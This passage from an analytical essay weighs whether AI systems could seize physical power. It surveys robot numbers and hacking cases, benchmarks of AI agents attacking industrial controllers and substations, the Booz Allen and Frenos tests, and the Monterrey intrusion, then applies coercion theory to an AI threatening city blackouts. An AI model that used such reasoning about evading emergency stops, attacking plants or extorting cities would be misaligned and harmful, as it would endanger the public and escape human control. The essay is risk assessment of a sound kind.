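Vivek and colleagues recommend segmentation for traffic too. If 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected cars, a break-in at one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting up the city. This works only if the networks do not share a flaw. It would offer little protection if all 20 accepted updates from the same supplier.

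### How many robots there are

Five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. The federation counts a machine only if it is a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", a term used in its *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026). Most of these are arms that work in one place.

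For other types, the federation publishes yearly sales rather than the number in use. Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives the newest figures, which come from a sample of 238 suppliers and so probably miss some sales.

| Type of robot | Number in 2025 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in operation | Welding, lifting and assembly within reach of one spot |
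| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold | Moving goods (nearly half of sales), guiding visitors, cleaning floors |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 sold | Surgery |
| Consumer robots | Almost 34.2 million sold | Household tasks |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold | Specialised tasks, often with a person controlling the robot remotely |

Humanoid robots most resemble the machines in stories about robot takeovers, but household and other consumer robots outsold them by almost 5,000 to one. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that many of the humanoids were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to collect data for training AI. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen in each plant.

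The figure of 7,000 leaves out smaller models such as the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 130 centimetres tall. But even several times that many robots would give an AI very few bodies. If the several hundred million AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario seized every full-size humanoid sold in 2025, they would have at most one robot for every 40,000 copies.

### What intruders could do with a robot

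Quarta and colleagues broke into the controller of a factory robot arm in a laboratory (*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, 2017). They found that an intruder could make the arm slightly inaccurate, so that it produced defective goods, or make it damage itself. An intruder could also give operators false information about the arm's state, which might lead someone to approach it when it was about to move. A slight inaccuracy could cost the owner more than a damaged arm, because the factory might ship thousands of faulty parts before anybody noticed.

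Published work on Unitree's robots has been mainly about spying and remote control. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) concludes that intruders could use a G1 to steal data or attack other computers. In a shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the G1 sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They also ran an AI agent on the robot and had the agent prepare an attack on other systems, such as Unitree's own servers. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security.

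Neither use needs the robot's arms. A hacked laptop on the same network could do much of the same, though it couldn't move to another room and point a camera at someone. Flaws that give an intruder control of a robot's movement matter more for physical force. The 2026 survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites a back door in Unitree's four-legged Go1 robot that let the maker, or anyone else with the right credential, control it remotely.

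In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how someone within Bluetooth range could take control of the computer that runs a G1's movement, cameras and speakers. A hacked G1 could infect another in range. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, and that Unitree has since released software that reportedly blocks the attack. Bluetooth usually works over tens of metres at most, so the infection might spread through a warehouse full of G1s, but it could reach another city only if someone took an infected robot there.

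The same article describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Someone connected to the robot's Wi-Fi could steer it without a password, and another flaw could let an attacker lock out the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no fix for either.

A new database suggests that robot makers are slow to repair such flaws. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched it in December 2026 with help from the security firm VicOne. About half of the 255 robot flaws it lists had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Intruders could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network, with no login and no action by the user. The group thinks 81 of the 255 could seriously endanger people. Researchers chose which flaws to look for and publish, so the figures don't show what share of the world's robots an intruder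 could control.

### Household robots in 2026

The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He used an AI coding assistant to study how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and found that the login for one vacuum also worked for thousands of others. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* (2026) puts the number at 6,700 and reports that the access included live video, floor plans and full remote control.

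A DJI spokesperson, quoted in PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* (2026), acknowledged only a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video. DJI released a fix within days of hearing from Azdoufal and reporters at The Verge, though Azdoufal said that other flaws remained.

Another researcher, known as tokay0, found a similar problem in Shark's robot vacuums. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., someone with a digital certificate taken from one vacuum could command others in the same region. Tokay0 took control of only one other vacuum, which he also owned, but in 24 hours he saw about 674,000 that appeared to have the command feature. Shark fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

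These two cases come closest to the mass takeover that writers on AI risk imagine, because one login or certificate might have given an intruder control of thousands of machines. But a robot vacuum weighs a few kilograms and can't open a door or pick up a tool. Intruders who took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 used them to spy on the owners, shout insults and harass the owners' dogs. An intruder could also blackmail people with embarrassing video from their homes, but a hacked security camera would work just as well.

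### A seized factory arm

A factory arm is much stronger than a vacuum cleaner, but it is bolted in place. An intruder who takes full control of an arm that can lift 150 kilograms and reach 2.5 metres in every direction can use it only on things that come within an area of about 20 square metres, usually inside a fence.

The arm also needs the right tool. If it holds a welding gun, it can't pick up a box unless the factory has installed a gripper and a way to change tools. If it has no camera, it moves to stored positions and relies on clamps to hold each part in exactly the right place. To make a different product, the intruder would probably need new clamps, which somebody would have to build and install.

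The arm would soon run out of parts. If it welds one a minute and its feeder contains 30, it can work for half an hour before a person or another machine must deliver more. An intruder who controlled the whole factory might keep parts coming for longer. If the factory already made something the intruder wanted, such as drones, the simplest plan might be to let production continue and change the delivery address. This would work only until the staff or the customers noticed.

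Workers can also stop the arm. The emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors through a circuit separate from the program that moves the arm, and brakes then hold the joints still. Opening the gate in the fence normally stops the arm too. In some newer robots, software enforces part of this protection, so an intruder might be able to remove limits on how fast or where the arm can move. Workers could still switch off the electricity to the whole work area.

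A seized robot arm could injure someone inside its safety fence, wreck the equipment around it or spoil products. An intruder who seized thousands of arms could do this in thousands of places, but the arms could not leave those places or work together.

### A seized mobile robot

An intruder who takes over a mobile robot can move it elsewhere, but its battery limits how far it can go. Suppose the robot is a humanoid that walks at one metre per second, carries ten kilograms and runs for two hours on a charge. It can walk about 7.2 kilometres before its battery is empty, or go 3.6 kilometres from its charger if it has to return. If it also has to work for an hour at its destination, it can go only 1.8 kilometres from the charger.

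The robot would have to walk for about five and a half hours to move one tonne of material 100 metres. Carrying 10 kg at a time, it would make 100 round trips of 200 metres each, or 20 kilometres in total, and would have to recharge twice. A forklift could do the job in one trip. With 100 robots, the intruder could move the tonne in under four minutes, but would then have 100 machines to charge and repair.

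Repairs would soon become a serious problem. If each robot broke down on average once every 200 hours of work, and 100 robots worked ten hours a day, about five would break down on the first day. Without repairs, about half would be out of use within two weeks. The robots might repair one another if they were skilled enough, but they would need spare motors, batteries and circuit boards, and therefore the factories that make them.

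The AI must also stay in control of the robot. If the AI runs on distant servers, the robot's owner can cut the connection by switching off the Wi-Fi. An AI small enough to run on the robot would avoid this problem, though it would probably be less capable. People nearby could also press the robot's stop button, close a door or push it over. Unlike an arm bolted to the floor, a mobile robot can move away from people trying to stop it.

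### Which limits would last

Some of these limits would remain no matter how many robots people built. Every robot needs energy and spare parts, and an emergency stop that does not depend on software can still halt it.

Other limits depend on what robots can't yet do well. Humanoids with good hands could load a factory arm, change its tool or plug in a driverless taxi, doing much of the work that arms and cars now need from people. An intruder who controlled humanoids, arms and cars together could do far more than with any one of them. A lack of skill in controlling robots may not hold an AI back for long, since AI agents have already moved a robotic arm in a laboratory.

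The small number of capable robots may also be temporary. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to The Straits Times. The 2026 figure is almost 13 times the sales that the International Federation of Robotics counted for 2025, so it may prove far too high. The federation points to high costs, missing safety standards and the lack of a strong business case. But if the forecast is roughly right, a flaw in one large maker's servers could expose as many humanoids as the Romo flaw exposed vacuums.

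Larger numbers of robots would also make some defences harder to use. A few workers can reach the stop buttons on five humanoids in a car plant, but probably not on 500 in a warehouse. They could instead cut power to the chargers, and robots with a two-hour battery would stop within hours. This would fail if the robots could reach another charger, or if they were strong enough to keep people away from the power switch.

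## How AI agents perform against control systems

People carried out almost all the known attacks on industrial equipment, so we can't tell from those attacks how well an AI would do. In 2026, several research groups measured this more directly by giving AI agents (AI models that can run programs and act on the results) a harmful goal and an imitation plant or network to attack. Each group tested a different part of the route from an office computer to a moving machine, and each left out some obstacles a real plant would have.

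### From the office network to the plant

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of these, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Another, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got stuck in those sections, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

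About a month later, in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview overcame that obstacle, finishing Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that no model had finished Cooling Tower before, and that abilities can jump between versions of the same model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

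An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. If the true success rate is 30%, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of at least one success. But this assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make later ones harder, as in AISI's tests, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gives the model its first foothold in a small, undefended network. At a real company, one failure that sets off an alarm might lead staff to find the intruder and block the way in. AISI says it does not know how the results would carry over to well-defended systems, and is building tests that include defenders.

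Newer models do better still on office networks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones. In July 2026, AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the most advanced models by only four to seven months. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a customer who misuses it, but nobody can block someone who is running a downloaded copy.

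Cost is unlikely to limit the number of attempts. A long attempt at one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. An attacker using Opus could try 1,000 such networks for about $85,000.

### Getting a controller to respond

Zhou and colleagues started their agents much further along, with a network connection to a PLC. They used real PLCs from four manufacturers, each connected to a simulated industrial process. The agents received the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and readings from the simulation. They also had public software for communicating with PLCs, but had to work out which protocol the PLC used and which of its stored values affected the process.

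Five AI models each attempted every combination of four controllers and four processes three times, for 240 runs in total. Each run allowed up to 100 actions and one hour.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
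| Held the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 |

The most runs failed at an early step, reading valid data from the controller. The agent never managed this in 98 runs, 96 of which were on just two of the four controllers. On the other two, it got a reading in nearly every run. Once an agent could read from a controller, it could almost always write to it as well. This is to be expected of equipment that doesn't check who is sending commands, though the researchers had also deliberately left these controllers open to changes.

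The overall success rate was 31.3%, but success rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19%). GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of controller and process, although it succeeded in all three runs with only nine of the 16 combinations. An attacker could choose the best model, so the average is a poor guide to the threat. GPT-5.6 Sol appears to outperform GPT-5.5 on AISI's office network, so the best success rate against control systems may soon exceed 79%.

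Zhou and colleagues also ran 60 tests on a simulated PLC that used one common protocol for all four processes. The agents changed a value that the process used in every test. So their trouble with the two difficult controllers came largely from unfamiliar interfaces, and a shared tool for communicating with those controllers might remove much of it.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) found a similar effect in tests on digital substations, where relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a network. The 81 tasks included reading configuration files, analysing recorded network traffic and changing the state of live devices, which the researchers imitated in software. The best of five models, GPT-5.1, scored 86.4% overall.

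All the models were better at reading about substations than at changing them. They knew the technical vocabulary, but on live devices they often tried to overwrite a measurement when they needed to change a control. GPT-5.1 completed about 60% of the live tasks with general-purpose tools and 98% with tools the researchers wrote for substation protocols. Across comparable runs of all five models and all types of task, the substation tools raised average success from 58.1% to 77.8%.

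Someone has to write such tools only once for each protocol, and other attackers can then copy them. This is a smaller obstacle than learning how each new plant works. Industroyer, the malware from the 2016 blackout in Kyiv, already contained similar tools for several power-system protocols.

Keppler and colleagues counted a task as complete when the imitation device, which carried no electricity, recorded the right change. In a working substation, the same change might open a breaker and cut power to a neighbourhood, or have no effect on customers if the grid could supply them by another route.

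### Holding a process in a bad state

In 62 of the 240 PLCBench runs, the agent changed a value that the process used but could not hold the objective for 30 seconds. Among runs in which the agent changed such a value, 25 of 34 succeeded with a single tank, but only 11 of 33 did with four connected tanks. The four-tank process was harder because the agent had to keep one tank nearly full and another about half full, and raising the level in one affected the others. The control program also kept counteracting the agent's changes.

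Agents did better when they could see more of the process. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs with the same models, controllers and processes, but also gave the agents readings of intermediate physical quantities, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent changes. The agents changed a relevant value in almost the same number of runs, 89 compared with 86, but they then held the objective in 57 of the 89 (64.0%), compared with 38 of the 86 (44.2%) in the original runs. The extra information seems to have helped the agents control the process after gaining access to it.

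The experiment doesn't show why, but delay is a likely reason. In the example town, the water level barely changes in the first minute after the pump stops. An agent that sees only the level might conclude that its command had failed and try something else. If it could also see the flow through the pump, it would know at once that the command had worked. With more readings, the agent would also see when the control program was starting to undo a change, and could respond in time.

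Operators need the same readings to run the plant, so removing them would be a bad defence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that not everyone who can see detailed readings should be able to change the process. A SCADA system used for daily operation usually has to allow both viewing and control, so separating them protects best against intruders who enter through a reporting system or an office account.

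GPT-5.5 had little trouble with the physical part of the task. It held the objective in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models did so in 37 of 97 such runs. None of the models had the control program or the equations of the process, but GPT-5.5 could partly work out how the process behaved by making a change and watching the readings. Stuxnet's makers spent years gathering this kind of knowledge.

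These processes were far simpler than a uranium plant, however, and the objectives were mild. In the single tank, the agent had to keep the water level above 85%, and automatic protection began to act at 90%. An agent could succeed by holding the level between those thresholds, without defeating the protection or spilling any water. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a weakness in how they programmed the protection, which guarded against extreme readings but allowed harmful conditions just short of them. They did not test whether such conditions would damage real equipment.

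Thirty seconds is also short compared with the eight hours it takes to empty the example town's tank. PLCBench's simulation had no operators, so an agent that could hold a process for 30 seconds might well hold it all day. At a real plant, operators may notice. The rules also let agents change stored values but not replace the controller's program, which intruders did at some American sites earlier in the year. The test may therefore underestimate what an agent could do to a PLC and overestimate the effect on a real plant.

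### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested much more of the attack route at once. Its laboratory in Virginia had a mock factory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The network had separate office, intermediate and production zones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that AI models met all eight of the firm's objectives. One run took just over 16 minutes from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone.

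Booz Allen published these preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two advanced models but declined to name them, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests. According to InfoCom, the operators gave the models the network's boundaries and some general directions, but the models had no program code or engineering documents.

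The agents also recovered from mistakes. In one test, a model altered the wrong version of an operator's screen, detected that nothing had changed, found the version in use and took over the display in the control room. It also discovered a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. From there it could have commanded the controllers and falsified what operators saw, as Stuxnet did. But taking over a screen is much easier than producing false readings that an experienced operator would believe for hours.

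A person had to approve each attempt to exploit a weakness and each physical action. This sensible safety rule makes the result harder to interpret, because the reviewer might have stopped a model from damaging the equipment it needed, or might only have slowed it down. A malicious user would not need these approvals, and without them the attack could have been faster but less reliable.

Meeting all eight objectives also doesn't mean that the models succeeded in every attempt. Firewalls, segmentation and security software delayed the models or blocked some of their actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command. In another run, a model could not start a motor remotely because a setting gave control to people at the machine. The models often found another way, but the published accounts describe no defenders working against them, and delaying an intruder is more useful when someone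 is watching for the intrusion.

In the last test, a model took a few minutes to find the robotic arm, gain administrator rights, work out the arm's safety zones and range of movement, and move it. This is good evidence that an AI can get a robot to move without a specialist to guide it, but not that it could make the robot do useful work.

In another result, a model recognised that a protective relay on the network was important for safety and worked out how it might take control of the relay. This is some evidence that AI could help intruders disable relays, as intruders in Kyiv tried to do in 2016, but a plan is weaker evidence than the movement of the arm.

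### The Frenos planning scores

The cybersecurity firm Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, and news reports in October 2026 gave confusing accounts of the results. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* also reports success in about 90% of attempts, but puts the three most capable models' "full success" rate at only 17.9% to 31.9%. A reader could easily conclude that most of the successful plans were incomplete.

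Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that Frenos tested six of the most advanced models and four open-weight ones. Three of the six scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%, and the other three scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model scored 5.2%.

The six advanced models averaged about 57%, assuming each made the same number of attempts. The 90% figure therefore fairly describes the best models but not advanced models in general. Frenos did not name any of the six, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the low scorers lacked the ability or refused some requests.

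Frenos also distinguished between finding a plan at least once, which it called coverage, and finding one reliably, which it called consistency. A model that succeeded in one of ten attempts at every scenario would have 100% coverage but only 10% consistency. Coverage matters more to a patient attacker who can check plans before using them, while consistency matters more to one who has to act on the first plan or wants an AI to attack many places unsupervised.

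Frenos ran 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 were single decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan and 576 were runs in a simulator. The models received information about the target, their existing access and the available actions, and had to arrange those actions into a sequence that reached the objective. They did not have to find the target or discover how the plant worked.

That leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult, and the mistakes an attacker would discover only by trying the plan. Even with so much information supplied, models sometimes omitted essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Booz Allen's models could notice that a change had failed and try again, which a model that only writes a plan cannot do. Frenos's 90% is better evidence that AI can help someone who already knows a lot about a plant than that it can attack an unfamiliar plant by itself.

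### AI in real intrusions

The person who broke into the Monterrey water utility in January 2026 set Claude's tasks, which included mapping the office network. Smart Water Magazine reports that Claude recognised an industrial gateway without any background on industrial control systems, studied the manufacturer's documentation and drew up the list of passwords to try. Claude could not get past the gateway's password.

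The attack was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations, in which the intruder also used OpenAI's GPT models. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes the findings of Dragos, which investigated the campaign with the security firm Gambit. The AI models wrote a 17,000-line program for stealing passwords and moving through networks the intruder had already entered. They also revised tools almost as fast as the intruder used them, but did not invent any new way to attack industrial equipment.

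Rahul Powar, who runs the security firm Red Sift, said that such tools were "lowering the barrier to entry almost to zero". In Monterrey, Claude helped the intruder find the way towards the plant much faster, but could not get past a password. The first version of Mythos Preview also got stuck before it reached the industrial part of Cooling Tower, and its successor got through a month later. A better model might therefore have found another route into the Monterrey plant, if there was one, though it would have been no better at guessing a long random password.

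In August 2026, a US government advisory warned of AI-assisted tools aimed at controllers made by Siemens, one of the largest suppliers of industrial equipment. The warning is not evidence that the tools have damaged a working plant. No one has publicly attributed the July 2026 attacks on American water systems or the shutdown of the British generator to AI.

ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* links the concern about Siemens controllers to an experiment by Forescout. Its researchers used AI to develop a way of running their own code on a real PLC, which gives an intruder deeper control than sending it ordinary commands. They succeeded only with a lot of expert help. The final stage alone cost more than $500 in AI fees, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, and an attempt to go further left the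 PLC permanently unusable.

The severity of that last failure depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to disrupt a plant might be satisfied with a broken controller, because the owner would have to find and install a replacement, but one trying to operate the plant would have lost the machine they needed. The mistake would also reveal an intruder who meant to stay hidden.

Forescout found that once its researchers could run code on the PLC, the AI produced several more working versions of the attack within minutes. The firm expects the cost of adapting an attack to similar devices to fall, but thinks substantial barriers remain. For now, most attackers have no reason to spend $500 and an expert's time on this, because so many controllers still have a factory password.

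### Less time and fewer specialists

AI has reduced the time that parts of an attack take. A person could have searched the Monterrey network, read the manual and written the tools, but probably not as quickly. Booz Allen's 16 minutes is not comparable with the nine months of preparation before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. Booz Allen's imitation factory was small, and the models did not have to choose a victim, wait for someone to open an infected email or coordinate a large blackout. But a defence that assumes weeks will pass between a break-in and the first dangerous command is much riskier than it was in 2015.

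AI also reduces the number of specialists an attacker needs. One person may understand office networks, another a particular make of PLC and a third the process it controls. GPT-5.5 had enough of the last two skills to succeed at least once with four makes of PLC and four processes, without needing to match the best specialist in any of them. This helps small groups most, because a government that wants to attack a power grid can already hire the specialists it needs.

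An attacker may still need people for longer or harder work. In 2025, the robot security company Alias Robotics entered an AI agent in an industrial security contest run by Dragos. The company's *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the agent scored points 37% faster in the early phase than the average of the top five human teams. The agent was in sixth place when the company paused it after 24 hours. Only the top three human teams solved the hardest problem, and the company concedes that its agent had limits in work lasting several days.

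Results from 2025 may already be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. These were mostly self-contained computer tasks, so the trend can't be extended directly to a boiler or a pump, but it suggests that ordinary IT obstacles are unlikely to hold up an AI for long.

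Knowledge of industrial plants may also become easier to get. The security firm Kaspersky believes industrial companies are giving public AI models their OT problems to solve, according to Help Net Security. A model could learn from this how plants of many kinds are typically set up and how they fail. To attack a particular plant, it would still need the details of that plant.

### Defended plants and many sites

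None of these experiments tested an AI agent against a working plant with a trained crew. An agent that acts within minutes might finish before the crew understood what was happening, but speed helps much less when the attack depends on a slow process, such as draining the example town's tank.

AI agents are also largely untested against separate safety systems. In PLCBench, the protective logic ran in the same controller that the agents could change. At a refinery, an agent might also have to defeat a separate safety system. If it could practise on the same equipment, it might avoid the kind of mistake that caused a shutdown and exposed Triton, but experimenting on the plant itself might trigger a similar shutdown.

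Whether an attack on many sites succeeded would depend on what the attacker needed to achieve. Suppose an agent had a 79% chance of success at each site, the rate GPT-5.5 achieved in PLCBench, and the outcomes were independent. If it attacked 100 similar pumps, it would take over about 79 of them, enough for widespread disruption. But a plan that required ten particular sites to fail together would work only about one time in ten.

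Real sites would not be independent, since many share a contractor or a password, and the first few attacks could warn the owners of the rest. Simultaneous attacks would leave no time for a warning, but the agent could not learn from failures at some sites before trying others. The researchers gave their agents one target at a time and restored the equipment between PLCBench runs.

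## Whether disruption can be turned into lasting power

An AI that stopped the pumps or opened the circuit breakers at hundreds of sites would not thereby gain control of any land, factories or workers. The fourth premise holds only if the effects of such disruptions last or build on one another.

The economist Thomas Schelling began *Arms and Influence* (1966) by distinguishing between taking something by force and threatening to hurt its owner unless they hand it over. An army can capture an oil field without the owner's consent, but a threat works only if the owner decides to give in, so whoever makes it must keep most of the harm in reserve and convince the owner that giving in will prevent it. An intruder who operates a seized factory has taken something by force, but one who merely stops or breaks machines has not yet taken anything or threatened anyone.

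### Damage that nobody exploits

In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) applies a similar distinction to attacks over the internet. He complains that people who warn about cyberwar describe what an attacker could do but seldom ask what the attacker would gain. Owners can repair most disabled power grids and airports quickly, at modest cost. Giving in would not recover what they lost in the meantime, so the loss alone gives them little reason to change course. In his view, the damage matters politically only if it shifts the balance of power or shows what the attacker could do later.

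Gartzke's main example is Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked the US fleet in December 1941 to gain time to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and fortify the western Pacific. He imagines that Japan's bombs could have disabled ships only for hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would have started a war against a fleet that would soon return to full strength, so the raid would have made sense only as the prelude to an invasion.

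A blackout is much like these imaginary bombs. It can help an army that is ready to move, as when cyberattacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, but an attacker with no army loses the advantage once power is restored. Gartzke concludes that such attacks mostly help states that are already strong, and Lindsay drew the same conclusion from Stuxnet.

The damage is temporary partly because opening a breaker does not break it, and partly because utilities can send repair crews. An AI could overwhelm the crews by attacking many places at once. But even an AI with every engineering skill would need people or machines on the ground to exploit the damage and hold whatever it had disrupted.

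The political scientist Lucas Kello, quoted in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*, objects that judging these attacks as acts of war misses many harms that fall between war and peace. He is right that a blackout can be a disaster even if the attacker conquers nothing. This risk is a good reason to protect the grid, but it doesn't explain how an attacker would gain control of anything.

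### A threat to cut off a city's power

Coercion might avoid the problem, because the victims would do the work. But Gartzke thinks threats over the internet are usually weak. The victim has to believe that the attacker can do serious damage, and the evidence that would convince the victim also helps the victim prevent the damage. He calls such capabilities "use and lose".

Suppose an AI can open the breakers at all 40 of a city's substations and cause a day-long blackout that would cost the city $20 million. It threatens to do this unless the city grants a concession worth $2 million. The city has received hoaxes before and thinks there is a 5% chance that this threat is real. Its expected loss from refusing is $1 million, less than the concession is worth, so it refuses.

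The AI then blacks out one district for ten minutes, at a time it had announced. The city now knows the threat is real. But the utility disconnects the substations from remote control and posts workers at each one. Its engineers think there is a 10% chance that the AI has another way in, and the workers could end a new blackout in a quarter of the time.

| Moment | Chance that the AI can carry out the threat | Cost of the blackout | Expected loss from refusing |
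|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| Just after it | 100% | $20 million | $20 million |
| After the utility responds | 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million |

The demonstration leaves the AI with a weaker threat than it started with, because the utility responds by disconnecting the substations. The city has good reason to pay only until that work is finished, so the AI must collect before then. If disconnecting them takes an hour, the city might manage to send money, but it could not build a server hall or change a law in that time. It could also break any promise once the substations were safe.

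Guarding the substations around the clock takes 120 eight-hour shifts a day. At $500 a shift, the city would spend $60,000 a day and take about a month to reach the $2 million that the AI demanded. Finding enough qualified workers would probably be harder than paying them.

To repeat the threat, the AI needs a capability that still works after the victim knows about it. Gartzke gives the example of American stealth aircraft, which other countries could not easily counter even when they knew about them. A flaw in controllers that the utility can't replace for years might work similarly, especially if workers could not run the equipment by hand.

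The AI could also keep finding new ways in. Gartzke thinks states with capable militaries are best placed to "reveal and replace", showing one capability while keeping another ready. If the city thought there was a 90% chance that the AI had another way in, its expected loss after disconnecting the substations would be $4.5 million, and paying $2 million would look reasonable. Finding new weaknesses takes expertise, so a very capable AI could probably loosen this limit.

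An AI could also gain leverage by threatening many cities at once. It could demonstrate the attack on one city and make demands of 50 others, which could not all borrow repair crews from one another. However, the demonstration would give the other cities some warning, and they could disconnect their own substations.

Even an attacker who can repeat an attack has to convince victims that giving in will end it. Gartzke points out that victims can't confidently give in to an anonymous attacker, since the demand might come from someone who had nothing to do with the attack. An AI could solve that problem by signing its messages with a cryptographic key, which would prove that they all had the same sender. But the signature would not prove that the AI would leave a city alone once it was paid. A city that had already paid twice might well spend the money on manual switches instead.

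### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) offers an explanation of why attackers rarely achieve effects on the scale that such threats would need. It treats hacking as a kind of subversion, in which an attacker secretly turns an opponent's own systems against them. A spy who takes a job in a factory and disguises sabotage as an accident is also using subversion, but without a computer.

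He compares operations by their speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of preparation to the effect. Intensity combines the severity of harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is the attacker's influence over the system and over the effects of tampering with it.

Improving an operation's speed, scale or control tends to make the other two worse. An attacker who prepares faster has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Attacking more targets gives more victims a chance to discover the operation. Limiting unintended damage takes extra work and usually means choosing fewer targets. Stuxnet had a lot of control but was very slow, taking five years to develop by Maschmeyer's account.

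He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine, measuring preparation from the earliest known activity.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Problem with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, but working again before the vote | Attackers overlooked the backups |
| Power distributors, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout of about six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
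| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout of 75 minutes | Malware sent commands to the wrong addresses |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Malware spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected | None of note |

Of the operations Maschmeyer examined, he thinks only NotPetya measurably changed the balance of power. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and reduced Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%. One anonymous expert estimated that it affected 500,000 computers. The United States responded with sanctions and later charged six Russian officers, and Ukraine continued to move closer to the European Union. BadRabbit reused much of NotPetya's code, but its makers kept tighter control over how it spread, and it achieved almost nothing.

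Russia made its largest gains in the period by methods other than hacking. It took Crimea with soldiers in unmarked uniforms, local allies and a referendum it organised from Moscow, and Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed.

These five cases fit the theory, but they are a small sample, and researchers attribute four of them to one group. Maschmeyer dates the preparation for both blackouts from emails sent in May 2014, so the 31 months for the second include the 19 for the first. If we count only the extra year, the attackers prepared the more ambitious blackout faster, though they were building on what they had learned from the first. His starting date also explains why he gives the 2015 operation about twice as long as the nine months found by E-ISAC and SANS.

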